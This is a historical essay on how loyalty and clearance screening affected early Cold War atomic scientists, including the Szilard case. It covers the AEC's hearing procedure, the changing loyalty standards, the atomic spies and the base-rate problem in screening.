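# Loyalty pressure on atomic scientists who warned about weapons in the early Cold War, and its lessons for AI researchers

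## What did the atomic scientists warn about, and who decided what they could know?

The atomic scientists' movement was a political campaign by American researchers, most of them young veterans of the Manhattan Project, the US Army's wartime effort to build an atomic bomb. It began in the autumn of 1945, weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Its members wanted civilians to run atomic energy at home and an international body to control it abroad. Several prominent scientists later advised against rushing to build the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon driven by nuclear fusion. Meanwhile, the wartime alliance with the Soviet Union turned into the Cold War, and the US government began to screen scientists for disloyalty. Officials investigated some of the campaigners and denied some of them a security clearance, which they needed to see secret information. In 1954 officials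 revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the atomic bomb.

Some of these people may have suffered for their warnings and others for old friendships or left-wing politics, and the mix of reasons differs from case to case. To separate these reasons, we first need to know what the scientists said in 1945 and 1946, and who controlled the facts they needed to keep saying it.

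### The argument of 1945

The warnings began inside the Manhattan Project. In July 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr argued in a top-secret memorandum, reproduced in Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*, that continued secrecy was a fallacy and that the powers had to exchange information openly. He put the case to Roosevelt and Churchill but persuaded neither. In June 1945 a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, addressed a longer paper, *The Franck Report* (1945), to the Secretary of War. The committee wrote that scientists abroad already knew the basic facts, that the United States could keep the bomb to itself for a few years at most, and that without international control an arms race would begin as soon as America revealed the weapon. Project officials were angry enough to ink out sentences in every copy. That summer Leo Szilard,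 a Hungarian-born physicist who had influenced the paper, also circulated a petition against using the bomb.

After Hiroshima the scientists could make their case in public. They argued that the bomb held no lasting secret, because any advanced country with enough money could repeat the work, and everyone now knew the most useful fact to hide, that such a bomb would explode at all. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran wartime science for the government, had likewise told the War Department in September 1944 that the American and British lead would last three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, about a year later than they predicted. Spies helped the Soviet effort, and the physicists Phelps and Pollard thought, in *Physics, Physicists and Security* (1956), that espionage might have brought the test forward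 by as much as a year. Secrecy could therefore have delayed the Soviet bomb by months, but it could not have kept the monopoly for good.

Many politicians believed there were "atomic secrets" that could be stolen. The Nation's *Atom Bomb* reported Truman's promise that the three nations holding the secret would keep it until someone found a way to control the bomb. Physics World's *Atomic secrets and the red scare*, a review of Jessica Wang's history of the period, traces the loyalty investigations that followed to this belief, which no serious scientist shared.

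The scientists also said there was no defence. One aircraft with one bomb could now destroy a city, so a defence that stopped nine bombers out of ten would still fail. Einstein, Bohr, Oppenheimer and others explained this to the public in *One World or None*, a one-dollar paperback published in 1946 that 100,000 people bought. Time's *World War III Preview* highlighted the estimate that a single bomb over Gramercy Park in Manhattan would kill 300,000 people.

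From these premises the scientists concluded that only international control could prevent a race. This was the weakest step in their case, because it required a judgement about Stalin's government as well as about physics. Ivan Oelrich, introducing a reprint in the Federation of American Scientists' *Revisiting One World or None* (2007), concedes that none of the book's contributors foresaw a world divided between two superpowers, and that they did not treat Russia as a potential enemy even though the early signs of trouble were clear. Senators made a similar complaint at the time, telling the campaigners that physicists had no competence in policy. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, wanted them to speak on political questions only as citizens and to say that they were doing so.

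### The fight over the law

Groups of scientists had formed at Chicago, Los Alamos and the uranium works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, but for two months they said little because the War Department had asked for their silence. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004) describes how this silence ended on 3 October 1945, when Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill written by the War Department. The May-Johnson bill would have put a part-time commission and a powerful administrator in charge of nearly all nuclear research. Anyone who broke a security rule would have risked ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. Scientists who had worked under the Army's strict wartime secrecy saw the bill as an open grab for military control. Drueding disagrees, since the bill neither required nor barred officers in the top posts. The House committee heard four witnesses,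 including General Leslie Groves, the Manhattan Project's military commander, and closed its hearings after one day. Protests from the laboratories forced it to hold a second.

The scientists were divided over the bill. On 11 October Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, the project's best-connected physicists, signed a telegram praising it. Herbert Anderson, a younger Los Alamos physicist, wrote that his confidence in these leaders was shaken: "I believe that these worthy men were duped". Oppenheimer, who later suffered the most famous punishment of the period, was still an insider. He shared many of the campaigners' aims but disliked their methods. He preferred to advise officials in private, and he telephoned Los Alamos to calm the protesters there.

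By 31 October delegates from every major project laboratory had gathered in Washington to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists. Of the 23 delegates at its office that November, only six were 35 or older. William Higinbotham of Los Alamos, its first chairman, worried that the group would scatter as people went back to their universities, so the founders opened membership to all scientists, and in early 1946 it became the Federation of American Scientists. According to its *Our History*, the federation had nearly 2,500 members by 1948. Its first campaign was against the May-Johnson bill. Letters poured into Congress, Truman withdrew his support, and by December 1945 the bill was dead.

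Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced a replacement bill on 20 December. It put full-time civilian commissioners in charge of atomic energy, kept scientific information open unless their commission restricted it, and allowed any later international treaty to override it. The scientists backed the bill, and for eight weeks it met little resistance. Then on 16 February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada whose members had passed on information about the bomb. Letters supporting the bill fell to a trickle almost overnight. Groves blamed "loose talk among irresponsible scientists" for leaks worse than any during the war. In April legislators changed the heading "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information" and reversed the rule, so that atomic information would be secret until the commission released it. In July Representative J. Parnell Thomas tried to stall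 the bill by pointing to an inquiry into alleged subversion at Oak Ridge.

Truman signed the McMahon Act on 1 August 1946. It gave the scientists the civilian control they had sought, but much less openness than they had wanted. Anyone who disclosed secret atomic data with intent to injure the United States could now face the death penalty if a jury recommended it. Opponents had also learned from the spy scare how easily they could turn a policy argument into one about loyalty, a year before the government had any general program for screening its employees.

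### The plan for international control

Most campaigners saw the domestic law as a preliminary. Above all, they wanted an agreement with the Soviet Union, and in the spring of 1946 the government seemed to want one too. Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson set up a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, head of a federal power agency, with Oppenheimer as its physicist. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* credits Oppenheimer with the central idea, an Atomic Development Authority that would hold a worldwide monopoly over the dangerous parts of the atomic industry. The Authority would own the uranium mines and the plants that made bomb material. This would make inspection simple, because any national mine or plant of that kind would itself be a violation. The consultants said nothing about punishing violators because they did not want to signal distrust.

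Truman gave the negotiation to Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents since the First World War. Baruch kept most of the scheme and added swift penalties that no member of the UN Security Council could veto. He presented it to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which every country would ban the bomb first and only then discuss how to verify the ban. Neither side compromised. The Soviet Union abstained when the UN commission voted on 31 December 1946, and by early 1947 the Baruch Plan had failed.

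People have argued since about whether Baruch's changes killed the plan. Summerscales (2026) writes in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that the Soviets had been cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal version but rejected Baruch's at once. But the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted freedom to pursue its own policies without outside control, and Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb. The Americans would not give up their own bombs until the controls were working. Softer terms on the veto would probably have prolonged the negotiation without changing the result.

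The failure left the scientists politically exposed. Their alternative to secrecy had depended on Soviet consent, and without it secrecy was the only policy on offer. Arguing for sharing atomic knowledge was ordinary government business in 1946, since the State Department had published a plan to do so, but a few years later having made that argument could look disloyal. Physics Today's *Planning reactions to the Oppenheimer security-clearance review* (2026) recounts that Oppenheimer's hopes for international control were among the views that brought him into conflict with officials.

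### Who held the information

The McMahon Act created the institutions that would judge these people. At the start of 1947, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), five civilians chosen by the president and confirmed by the Senate, took over the laboratories, bomb plants and secrets from the Army. A General Advisory Committee (GAC) of nine outside experts, which Oppenheimer chaired until 1952, gave the AEC scientific advice. In Congress, an 18-member Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversaw both. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, which considers the Joint Committee as a model for overseeing intelligence, explains that the committee alone wrote atomic legislation and saw data closed to every other committee.

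The House Committee on Un-American Activities (HUAC), which dated from 1938, also investigated alleged Communists. It had no say over clearances, but it could ruin a reputation in public. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* required the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) to report on the "character, associations, and loyalty" of everyone the AEC hired, and of every contractor's employee who needed restricted data. That term covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or generating power from it, except what the AEC chose to release. This gave the FBI more work than it could handle. By 1951 it was lobbying to be rid of much of it, and the following year Congress transferred many of the cases to the Civil Service Commission, according to the National Archives' *Classification 116*.

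The AEC made the final decision on each person, and the wartime record shows how much discretion such decisions allow. In 1942 the Navy refused to clear Arthur Compton, already one of the leading scientists in the bomb research, because he had signed petitions it thought too radical. Bush overruled the Navy, reasoning that the project needed such people and that a scientist was less dangerous under a secrecy oath and observation than outside the project. Compton was protected because the government could not do without him, and he went on to run the Chicago laboratory.

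After the war a physicist without clearance could lose his livelihood, because he could not work on weapons or hold a job inside the AEC. The AEC also funded research elsewhere. *The AEC's Physics Research*, a speech Johnson gave in 1953 as the agency's research director, reports that the AEC had paid for the work behind 94 of the 123 papers on cosmic rays, mesons, neutrons and nuclear reactions at that spring's American Physical Society meeting. Most of that research was unclassified, and more than 900 of the scientists and students doing it worked in universities and other outside institutions, so a professor who lost clearance could in principle carry on with basic physics.

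The loss of influence was harder to escape, because a physicist needed access to warn with authority, and the AEC could withdraw that access. The GAC gave its advice in secret, and a scientist outside the system could not learn how many bombs the country had or whether a new design would work. Officials could answer any outside critic by saying he did not know the facts. A scientist with access knew them but risked prison for repeating them in public.

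### The shocks, 1947 to 1954

The rules stayed broadly the same over the next few years, but the people applying them took a harsher attitude. These events contributed most to that change.

- 21 March 1947: Truman ordered a loyalty check on every civilian employee of the federal government, nine days after asking Congress for aid to Greece and Turkey against Communism.
- 29 August 1949: The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb. Truman told the public on 23 September. The scientists had predicted something of the kind, but many Americans concluded that spies must have given the bomb away.
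- 31 January 1950: Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead. The GAC had advised against a crash effort three months earlier.
- 2 February 1950: British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and had confessed to passing bomb designs to the Soviets. A week later Senator Joseph McCarthy began his public accusations that Communists were working in the State Department.
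- 25 June 1950: North Korea invaded the South, and American troops were soon fighting a Communist army. In July the FBI arrested Julius Rosenberg, whose brother-in-law had been a machinist at Los Alamos.
- 1 November 1952: The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen device in the Pacific. The explosion was about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.
- 12 August 1953: The Soviet Union tested a bomb that drew part of its force from fusion.
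- 1 March 1954: An American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll ran to more than twice its predicted power and dropped fallout on Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Oppenheimer's hearing opened six weeks later.

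## How did a loyalty or clearance case work, and did it catch spies?

From March 1947 two government systems screened American scientists. The loyalty program covered civilian employees of the federal government, more than two million people according to the encyclopedia entry *Executive Orders 9835 and 10450 (1947, 1953)*. The AEC's clearance system covered anyone who would handle restricted data, whoever employed them. A physicist at the National Bureau of Standards answered to a loyalty board, while one at Los Alamos, which the University of California ran under contract, answered to the AEC. The AEC's own staff came under both systems. vLex's *Loyalty-Security Programs* describes further schemes for the armed services, defence contractors and merchant seamen, which together subjected many millions of Americans to some form of screening.

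Loyalty boards judged whether a person was disloyal, but the AEC applied a broader test. After the FBI reported on a person, the Atomic Energy Act required the AEC to determine that giving him access to restricted data would not "endanger the common defense and security". A loyal person could fail this test because he drank too much or had a Communist brother. A federal employee whose department found him disloyal lost his job, but a contractor's employee who failed the AEC's test lost only his access to restricted data, and the contractor could keep him on if it had unclassified work for him.

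The AEC also had to judge people whom the Army had already let in. On 14 November 1946, a few weeks before handing over the atomic project, General Groves wrote to David Lilienthal, who was to chair the new commission. Groves admitted he had cleared some people despite "considerable doubt as to their character, associations, and absolute loyalty", because the project needed their knowledge or because investigators had run out of time. He now saw no reason to keep them. *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) prints the letter and traces the quarrel that followed. Lilienthal answered that Groves could hardly have thought these people a critical hazard, since he had kept them for more than a year after Hiroshima. Groves replied that removing people took time. In 1954 he explained that he had put the advice in writing so that Lilienthal would always be thinking about the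 record and have to act.

Wellerstein reads the exchange as each official making sure the other would take the blame. It also shows that a wartime clearance counted for little after the war. The Act let former Manhattan Project staff keep their access while the FBI investigated them again, and the AEC then judged facts that the Army had known and overlooked. The wartime need that had protected Arthur Compton mattered much less by 1947.

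### From a name check to a verdict

A case began with a records check. *Executive Order 9835* (Truman Library) required investigators to consult the files of the FBI, the Civil Service Commission, military intelligence, HUAC and the local police, then schools, former employers and references. For most federal employees the inquiry went no further. If the check turned up any derogatory information bearing on loyalty, agents began a full field investigation and interviewed people who had known the employee. The AEC, however, required a field investigation of everyone who needed access to restricted data, even if the files were clean.

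The order listed the activities that could count against someone. Most were grave, such as espionage, treason, advocating violent revolution or serving another government's interests. The last item, which affected far more people, was membership in, affiliation with or "sympathetic association" with any group that the Attorney General designated as totalitarian, fascist, communist or subversive. He designated groups after his own investigation, and the order gave them no hearing. It also set no limit on how old an association could be, so a donation from the 1930s could come up in 1948. Truman tried to calm fears about this in a November 1947 statement (Truman Library, 1947). He said that membership was "simply one piece of evidence", and that rumour, gossip or suspicion would not be enough to dismiss anyone.

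Rumour and gossip went into the files. The historian's *Notes for Chapter Ten*, on the Brotherhood of the Bomb website, describes a letter in the FBI's file on Oppenheimer that reported "a very husky rumor" that he had told the Russians everything. The FBI's informant turned out to be a 12-year-old boy. Security officers also had a broad idea of subversion. At Oak Ridge, according to the National Archives' *RG 326*, their files included bulletins on the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, the country's main civil rights organisation.

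Many informants spoke on condition of anonymity. Executive Order 9835 let the FBI withhold an informant's name even from the department that employed the suspect. To do so, the FBI had to describe the informant well enough for officials to weigh the report and state in writing that secrecy was essential. A board could therefore end someone's career on the word of a person none of its members could identify. The FBI withheld names because it was running informants inside the Communist Party, and a single public appearance would have ended an informant's usefulness.

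At the AEC, a security officer read the finished report and granted clearance if it contained nothing derogatory. If it contained something minor, a colleague read it again, and the AEC usually cleared the person and told the local office about the problem. In a more serious case, officials could invite the person to explain the information in an informal interview. If that did not resolve their concerns, the AEC began formal proceedings, which followed these steps under its September 1950 rules.

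1. The local AEC manager handed the person a letter setting out the charges in as much detail as he thought security allowed. The person had ten days to answer in writing and ask for a hearing. If he did not, officials decided the case on the file.
2. The manager appointed a Personnel Security Board of three people, all with Q clearances, and tried to include someone who knew the person's field. The person had 72 hours to object to a member, but the manager who had chosen the board also ruled on the objection.
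3. The board met in private. The person could bring a lawyer and call witnesses. The board could read the FBI's reports, but he and his lawyer could not. It could accept hearsay and could hold his silence against him. If the FBI was protecting a witness, he could not question that witness.
4. The board voted by majority and had to say which charges it found true. If it could not find that clearance would be safe, it had to recommend denial.
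5. The manager reviewed the case together with a report on how losing the person would affect the atomic program, which the person was not allowed to see. Someone who faced a denial had five days to ask for a review by a second board in Washington. The AEC's general manager then made the final decision.

The sequence was similar in the loyalty program. A board of at least three people from the employee's own department heard the case. He could appeal to the head of the department and then to a Loyalty Review Board of outside citizens, which could only advise. Boards in both systems were told that they were holding an inquiry, not a trial, so they did not have to follow a trial's rules of evidence. The AEC's rules offered real protections, though officials breached several of them in Oppenheimer's case in 1954. Younger scientists got these protections late. Until September 1950, an applicant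 for a first job on AEC work had no right to a hearing, and officials could reject him based on an investigator's report he had never seen.

### Oak Ridge and Robert Vought, 1948

The AEC was still working out its procedure when the first group of cases arose at Oak Ridge, and it adopted interim rules for hearings on 15 April 1948. The Oak Ridge scientists' association printed the charges against its members in its *Security Bulletin*, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reprinted them in July 1948 with an account of the hearings. Because the hearings were closed and the FBI's reports were secret, the letters of charges were almost the only evidence outsiders had of what the AEC considered suspicious.

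Morale at the laboratory was already bad. *Atomic Shield*, the AEC's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, describes Oak Ridge scientists talking of resigning in early 1948 because an industrial contractor, Carbide, was taking over and the AEC had not started on the new buildings it had promised. Anyone who left that year may have had several reasons, so a count of departures would not measure the effect of the clearance cases.

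The case of Robert Vought is clearer. Vought was a young physicist who had earned his doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania under William Stephens. In the autumn of 1945, Stephens and eight colleagues held a seminar to figure out how the atomic bomb worked, starting from what the government had already published, and then set about publishing the results. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* explains that they opposed scientific secrecy in principle and that the War Department disagreed. Vought took part in the project.

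In 1948 the AEC questioned Vought's fitness for clearance and gave him a hearing, though by then he had accepted a job outside its control. Wang (2016), in *A State of Rumor*, notes that the Pennsylvania seminar took up much of the hearing, although it was not among the charges. In February 1949 the AEC's director of security, John Gingrich, wrote to Vought that his employment on classified work "would not have endangered the common defense and security". Wang adds that if the case had come up a few years later, Vought would not have had a hearing, because his new job would have made the question moot.

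Vought cleared his name, but the letter came too late to matter for the job. Officials had not accused him of doing anything wrong by joining the seminar, yet he had to spend much of his hearing explaining it. He had to account for his views on secrecy once the investigation had begun, though this does not prove that they caused it. Physics World includes Vought among the scientists whose loyalty the government questioned without due process of law. That fairly describes the secret reports and unnamed informants, but Vought did at least have a list of charges, a hearing and a written verdict in his favour, which an applicant in the same year could not demand.

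### How the test moved

Twice in six years, presidents rewrote the question that loyalty boards had to answer. The rules of procedure changed less.

| Order | Date | What officials had to decide | If the evidence was evenly balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9835 (Truman) | 21 March 1947 | Are there "reasonable grounds" to believe the person is disloyal? | The person stayed |
| 10241 (Truman) | 28 April 1951 | Is there a "reasonable doubt" about the person's loyalty? | The person could lose the job |
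| 10450 (Eisenhower) | 27 April 1953 | Is employing the person "clearly consistent" with national security? | The person lost the job |

Truman (1951), in *Amending Executive Order No. 9835*, replaced only one sentence of the program's rules. Wulf (1976), in *An Administrative History of Personnel Security Programs in the Atomic Energy Commission*, explains that he did so because officials had read the 1947 wording as requiring them to find that a person actually was disloyal, and it had come to seem too restrictive. Wulf was an AEC security officer and broadly sympathetic to screening, but she calls the changes a hardening of the standard, which put more of the burden on employees to clear themselves.

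Eisenhower's order, reproduced in DocsTeach's *Security Requirements for Government Employment*, went further. It added new grounds, including unreliable behaviour, false statements or omissions, heavy drinking, drug addiction, "sexual perversion" (by which officials meant homosexuality), serious mental illness, and any fact suggesting that someone could put the person under pressure. Officials could now decide for themselves that a group was subversive, without relying on the Attorney General's list. In October 1953 Eisenhower added another ground, refusing to answer a congressional committee by invoking the right against self-incrimination. The original order also stopped the Loyalty Review Board from taking new appeals, so department heads now had the final say. It told departments to reopen old cases in which they had made a full field investigation but used a weaker test.

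Suppose a chemist does unclassified work in a Department of Agriculture laboratory. In 1938 she gave five dollars to a committee for Spanish refugees that the Attorney General later put on his list. Her husband's brother is a Communist and comes to dinner once a month. An unnamed informant told the FBI that in 1946 she said the Russians ought to know about the bomb. She drank heavily for some months in 1944 after a death in the family, and she left a short job off her application form. Nobody has reported that she joined the party or passed anything to anyone.

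In 1947 a board has to ask whether all this gives reasonable grounds for believing that she is disloyal, and it decides that she can keep her post. The donation was small and long ago, and she isn't responsible for her brother-in-law's politics. Her remark about the Russians was an opinion, and the State Department had published a plan to share atomic knowledge the year she made it. The drinking and the missing job have nothing to do with loyalty.

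In 1951 her file is the same, but the board no longer has to believe that she is disloyal to rule against her. A reasonable doubt about her loyalty is enough. If a member cannot quite dismiss the informant's report, whether that doubt is reasonable depends a good deal on the member, so she might or might not be cleared.

In 1953 her department has to reopen her case and decide whether employing her is clearly consistent with national security. The drinking and the omission now count against her in their own right, and her brother-in-law is someone who could put pressure on her. The official in charge could still keep her, but he would have to declare her safe despite this file, and he would be blamed if she later turned out to be a spy. She loses her job, although nothing she has done since 1947 counts against her.

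Scientists who needed AEC clearance had always faced something close to the 1953 test, because the Atomic Energy Act required the AEC to find that access would be safe. In January 1949 the AEC published criteria that softened this requirement. Some kinds of derogatory information were enough to presume that a person was a risk. For other kinds, officials were to consider how long ago the conduct had happened and how the person had behaved since.

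### How many people lost their jobs

Between 1947 and 1953, Wulf reports, investigators sent the files of 26,236 people to loyalty boards. When the program ended, the boards had cleared or were still considering 18,279 of them. Another 6,828 cases lapsed because the person withdrew an application, and 569 went to the Army. The government removed or refused to hire 560 people on loyalty grounds, about 2 per cent of the total. Dismissals were also rare in wartime. In 1942 the FBI reviewed several thousand complaints against federal employees, and departments dismissed 36 people. A committee of officials concluded that the results were "utterly disproportionate to the resources expended".

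Historians often quote a much larger estimate of about 2,700 dismissals and 12,000 resignations. It covers the years to 1956, including three years of Eisenhower's program, which had a lower standard and a longer list of grounds for dismissal. The two counts also differ in how they cover people who left. Wulf's 6,828 includes applicants who took better offers and others who did not want to fight, and she has no separate figure for employees who resigned when they learned of an investigation. Nobody knows how many of the 12,000 resigned for that reason.

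The Eisenhower administration publicised large totals of "security risks" it had removed, and many listeners assumed that these were Communists. Wulf describes a Senate inquiry which found that the totals mixed disloyal people with heavy drinkers and others considered unsuitable, and that only a small share had been removed on loyalty grounds. All of these figures cover federal jobs and leave out the AEC's contractors, who employed most of the scientists at the weapons laboratories, so they don't show how many atomic scientists lost clearance.

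### How officials found the atomic spies

The Soviet Union did have spies in the Manhattan Project, and some of them did serious damage. Klaus Fuchs came to America with the British team in late 1943 and worked first on separating uranium by gaseous diffusion, then on weapon design at Los Alamos. In 1945 he gave a courier, Harry Gold, a detailed written description of the plutonium bomb, including its dimensions and the way its explosives crushed the core. Theodore Hall, a Harvard physicist who was 19 when he approached Soviet intelligence in the autumn of 1944, gave them a separate account of the same method, which let Moscow check one source against the other. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, supplied much cruder information in sketches of the moulds for the explosive charges and of the bomb itself. The first Soviet bomb, in 1949, closely followed the American design.

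Army codebreakers did the most to expose these spies. During the war the United States collected thousands of coded Soviet cables. The Soviets had enciphered them with pages of random numbers, a method nobody can break if each page is used only once, but the printers had made duplicates and Soviet offices used some pages twice. From 1943 the codebreakers, in a secret project later called Venona, used these repeats to read parts of the cables. In 1949 they found a wartime report on gaseous diffusion that the FBI traced to Fuchs, who confessed to a British interrogator in January 1950. His description of his courier helped the FBI find Gold, who confessed that May and led agents to Greenglass. Greenglass then named his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg.

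The codebreakers also read a 1944 cable that gave Hall's real name. FBI agents questioned him in 1951 and he denied everything. The government had no other good evidence and would not reveal in court that it was reading Soviet codes, so Hall went free. He admitted what he had done only after the government published the decrypts in 1995, according to *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* (Klehr and Haynes, 2023).

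The subject of that article, the chemist Clarence Hiskey, is the best example of a spy whom ordinary screening could have stopped. A former teacher told the FBI in 1941 that Hiskey was a Communist. His old professors told Army investigators that he was "an out-and-out Red", but Columbia University's part of the bomb project hired him anyway. In 1944, after another tip, the Army followed him and saw him meet Arthur Adams, a Soviet military intelligence officer. It dealt with him by calling him up as a reserve officer and sending him to a base near the Arctic Circle. An investigator who searched his luggage on the way found seven pages of secret notes on the project. The government never charged him, because a trial would have revealed the bomb project and because some of the FBI's evidence came from illegal searches.

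No loyalty board or AEC security board exposed any of these four men. They had little chance to, since Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass had all left Los Alamos by the end of 1946, before the loyalty program existed. But defenders of screening have a good case that a strict program would have kept most of them out in the first place. Soviet intelligence recruited many of its American sources from the Communist Party and its circle. Hiskey was an active Communist at university, and Greenglass had belonged to the Young Communist League. Fuchs had joined the German party before he fled the Nazis. British officials had received a report of this from the German authorities but cleared him anyway, and the Americans relied on the British check. In these cases, officials had the relevant fact or could have found it, but they ignored it or let the needs of the project outweigh it. Hall, a brilliant teenager,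 would have been harder to stop, since many other students also had left-wing friends.

Screening after 1947 may also have deterred recruits or kept out spies who never applied, and nobody can count those people. There was a case for excluding active Communists from weapons laboratories, but boards mostly examined far weaker evidence, such as a relative's politics, an old donation or an opinion about sharing atomic energy. Very many loyal people had something similar in their past.

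### Why a good test still flags mostly innocent people

Because spies were rare, even an accurate screening process would have flagged far more innocent people than spies. As an illustration, with figures that don't come from any real program, suppose that a million people need screening and 100 of them are spies. Suppose also that the process flags 90 per cent of the spies and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everyone else, which is far better than a name check could achieve. It would flag 90 spies and about 10,000 innocent people.

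| | Spies | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 |
| Passed | 10 | 989,901 |

The process flags 10,089 people, and only one in 112 is a spy. Dismissing them all would remove 9,999 innocent people and still leave ten spies at work. The assumed false-alarm rate is plausible, since the 26,236 cases that reached loyalty boards amount to roughly 1 per cent of the federal workforce.

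The flag is still useful because it gives investigators a much better idea of whom to watch than they had before the screening, when one person in 10,000 was a spy. If they can then apply another test of the same accuracy that relies on different evidence, 81 spies and about 100 innocent people remain, few enough to investigate properly. The Army did something like this with Hiskey. It followed him after a tip about his politics, and the surveillance led to Adams. Venona was better still, because a Soviet cable about a source at Los Alamos did not depend on what his neighbours thought of him. A loyalty board had no such independent evidence. It read the same FBI report that had raised the suspicion and heard from the suspect's friends, and a careful spy could find friends to vouch for him as easily as anyone else.

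How much this matters depends on how one weighs the two kinds of mistake. Someone who thinks another spy like Fuchs could lead to the destruction of a city may accept thousands of lost jobs to prevent it, and security officials often argued that clearance was a privilege and refusing it was not a punishment. But the innocent people in the right-hand column would have included scientists whose work the weapons program needed, so these mistakes also did some harm to security. The ten missed spies would carry on with a clean record, having just been cleared.

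### What the courts took away

The Supreme Court began to limit these programs in 1955, a year after Oppenheimer lost his clearance. The justices ruled on whether officials had exceeded the powers that Congress or the president had given them. They avoided the constitutional question of whether the government could ruin someone on the word of an unnamed informant.

*Peters v. Hobby* (1955) concerned John Peters, a Yale professor of medicine who advised the Public Health Service for a few days a year and saw no classified material. His agency's board cleared him twice. The Loyalty Review Board then took up the case on its own initiative and in 1953 found a reasonable doubt about his loyalty, relying partly on informants, not all of whom were known even to its own members. The Supreme Court ruled that the Board had no power to do this, because Truman's order allowed it to review only cases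 in which a lower board had recommended dismissal, and Peters had been cleared.

*Cole v. Young* (1956) went further. Kendrick Cole was a food and drug inspector dismissed by his department over his links to an allegedly subversive group. The Court held that the 1950 law behind Eisenhower's order allowed summary dismissal only from jobs that affected national security, so Eisenhower could not extend it to all federal jobs. Under this ruling, the chemist in the invented file would have kept her job. The ruling did little for the atomic scientists, because the AEC treated all its posts as sensitive.

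The ruling that mattered most to them was *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). William Greene, an engineer at a private defence firm, had lost his clearance and then his job because of reports that he had associated with Communists, without ever being able to question the people who made them. The Court found that neither Congress nor the president had explicitly authorised a clearance program that did not let people confront and cross-examine their accusers. Eisenhower responded in February 1960 with an order that gave contractors' employees this right, with exceptions. The AEC adopted new rules in 1962, and Wulf calls it the first agency to let both employees and applicants demand to confront their accusers. An agency could still keep an informant from being questioned if its head certified that he was engaged in secret intelligence work and that naming him would seriously harm the national interest.

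## How was Leo Szilard treated?

No board ever heard Leo Szilard's case, so the rules about charges, hearings and witnesses did not help him. He had done as much as anyone to start the atomic project. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933, and in 1939 he helped Einstein draft the letter that warned Roosevelt about a German bomb. He was also an early advocate of secrecy. His biographer recounts in the Nuclear Museum's *William Lanouette's Interview* that Szilard got the British Admiralty to keep his chain-reaction patent secret in the 1930s and later talked a reluctant Enrico Fermi out of publishing their results. General Groves, who took over the project in September 1942, nevertheless came to see him as its chief troublemaker.

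### The draft of October 1942

Szilard and General Leslie Groves met in Chicago on 5 October 1942 and disliked each other at once. Szilard thought scientists should run the project. He also objected to compartmentalization, the Army's rule that people could discuss only what their own jobs required. Later that month Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, tried to move Szilard out of it and worried that he would leave and take what he knew with him.

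On 28 October Groves drafted a letter to the Attorney General for the Secretary of War to sign. *The plot against Leo Szilard* (Wellerstein, 2015) prints the text. Groves called Szilard an "enemy alien" and asked that he "be interned for the duration of the war". Szilard was legally an enemy alien because he had a German passport and did not become an American citizen until 1943, but he was a Jewish refugee who had fled Berlin when Hitler took power. The only reason Groves gave for interning him was that the project would have to do without Szilard, who had worked on one of the War Department's most secret projects. He did not accuse Szilard of leaking or spying.

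Groves never sent the letter. The Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard* attributes this to a hasty telegram from Compton. Wellerstein writes that Compton and Szilard came to an agreement, so the danger of Szilard leaving passed. Lanouette told the Nuclear Museum that Groves took the request as far as the office of the Secretary of War, which turned it down on Compton's advice. Compton is central to two of these accounts and probably all three. He also found Szilard exasperating, but he seems to have done more than any legal safeguard to keep Szilard out of a camp.

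### What the surveillance found

The Army had been wrong about Szilard before. In August 1940 its intelligence branch reported on him and Fermi. *Fermi and Szilard* (Byers, 2002) reproduces the report, which officers credited to "highly reliable sources". In Lanouette's paraphrase, Szilard was sympathetic to the Germans and unfit for secret work. At the time, the secret work consisted almost entirely of what he and Fermi already knew. The FBI then interviewed Einstein, who vouched for both men, and the government released the research money.

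Groves's agents followed Szilard at various times from 1942. When security officials suggested stopping in June 1943, Groves ordered them to continue "despite the barrenness of the results". He reasoned that a spy could pass on vital information with one letter or telephone call every three months, and that they could not disregard Szilard until they knew he was completely reliable.

Groves was right that a spy needs little contact. Theodore Hall did great damage at Los Alamos without the Army noticing. But no amount of surveillance could have met Groves's condition, since even a year without suspicious contacts proved nothing. When the Army followed Clarence Hiskey in 1944, it soon saw him meet a Soviet officer. The agents following Szilard mostly recorded where he went, and he often knew they were there. Byers, who worked for him in the 1950s, recalls his stories of shaking off the agents,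 then greeting them and inviting them for coffee on a cold Chicago day. In a comment on Wellerstein's article, Gene Dannen, who has published many of Szilard's wartime papers, writes that agents also searched Szilard's rooms repeatedly and monitored his mail and telephone, all without warrants.

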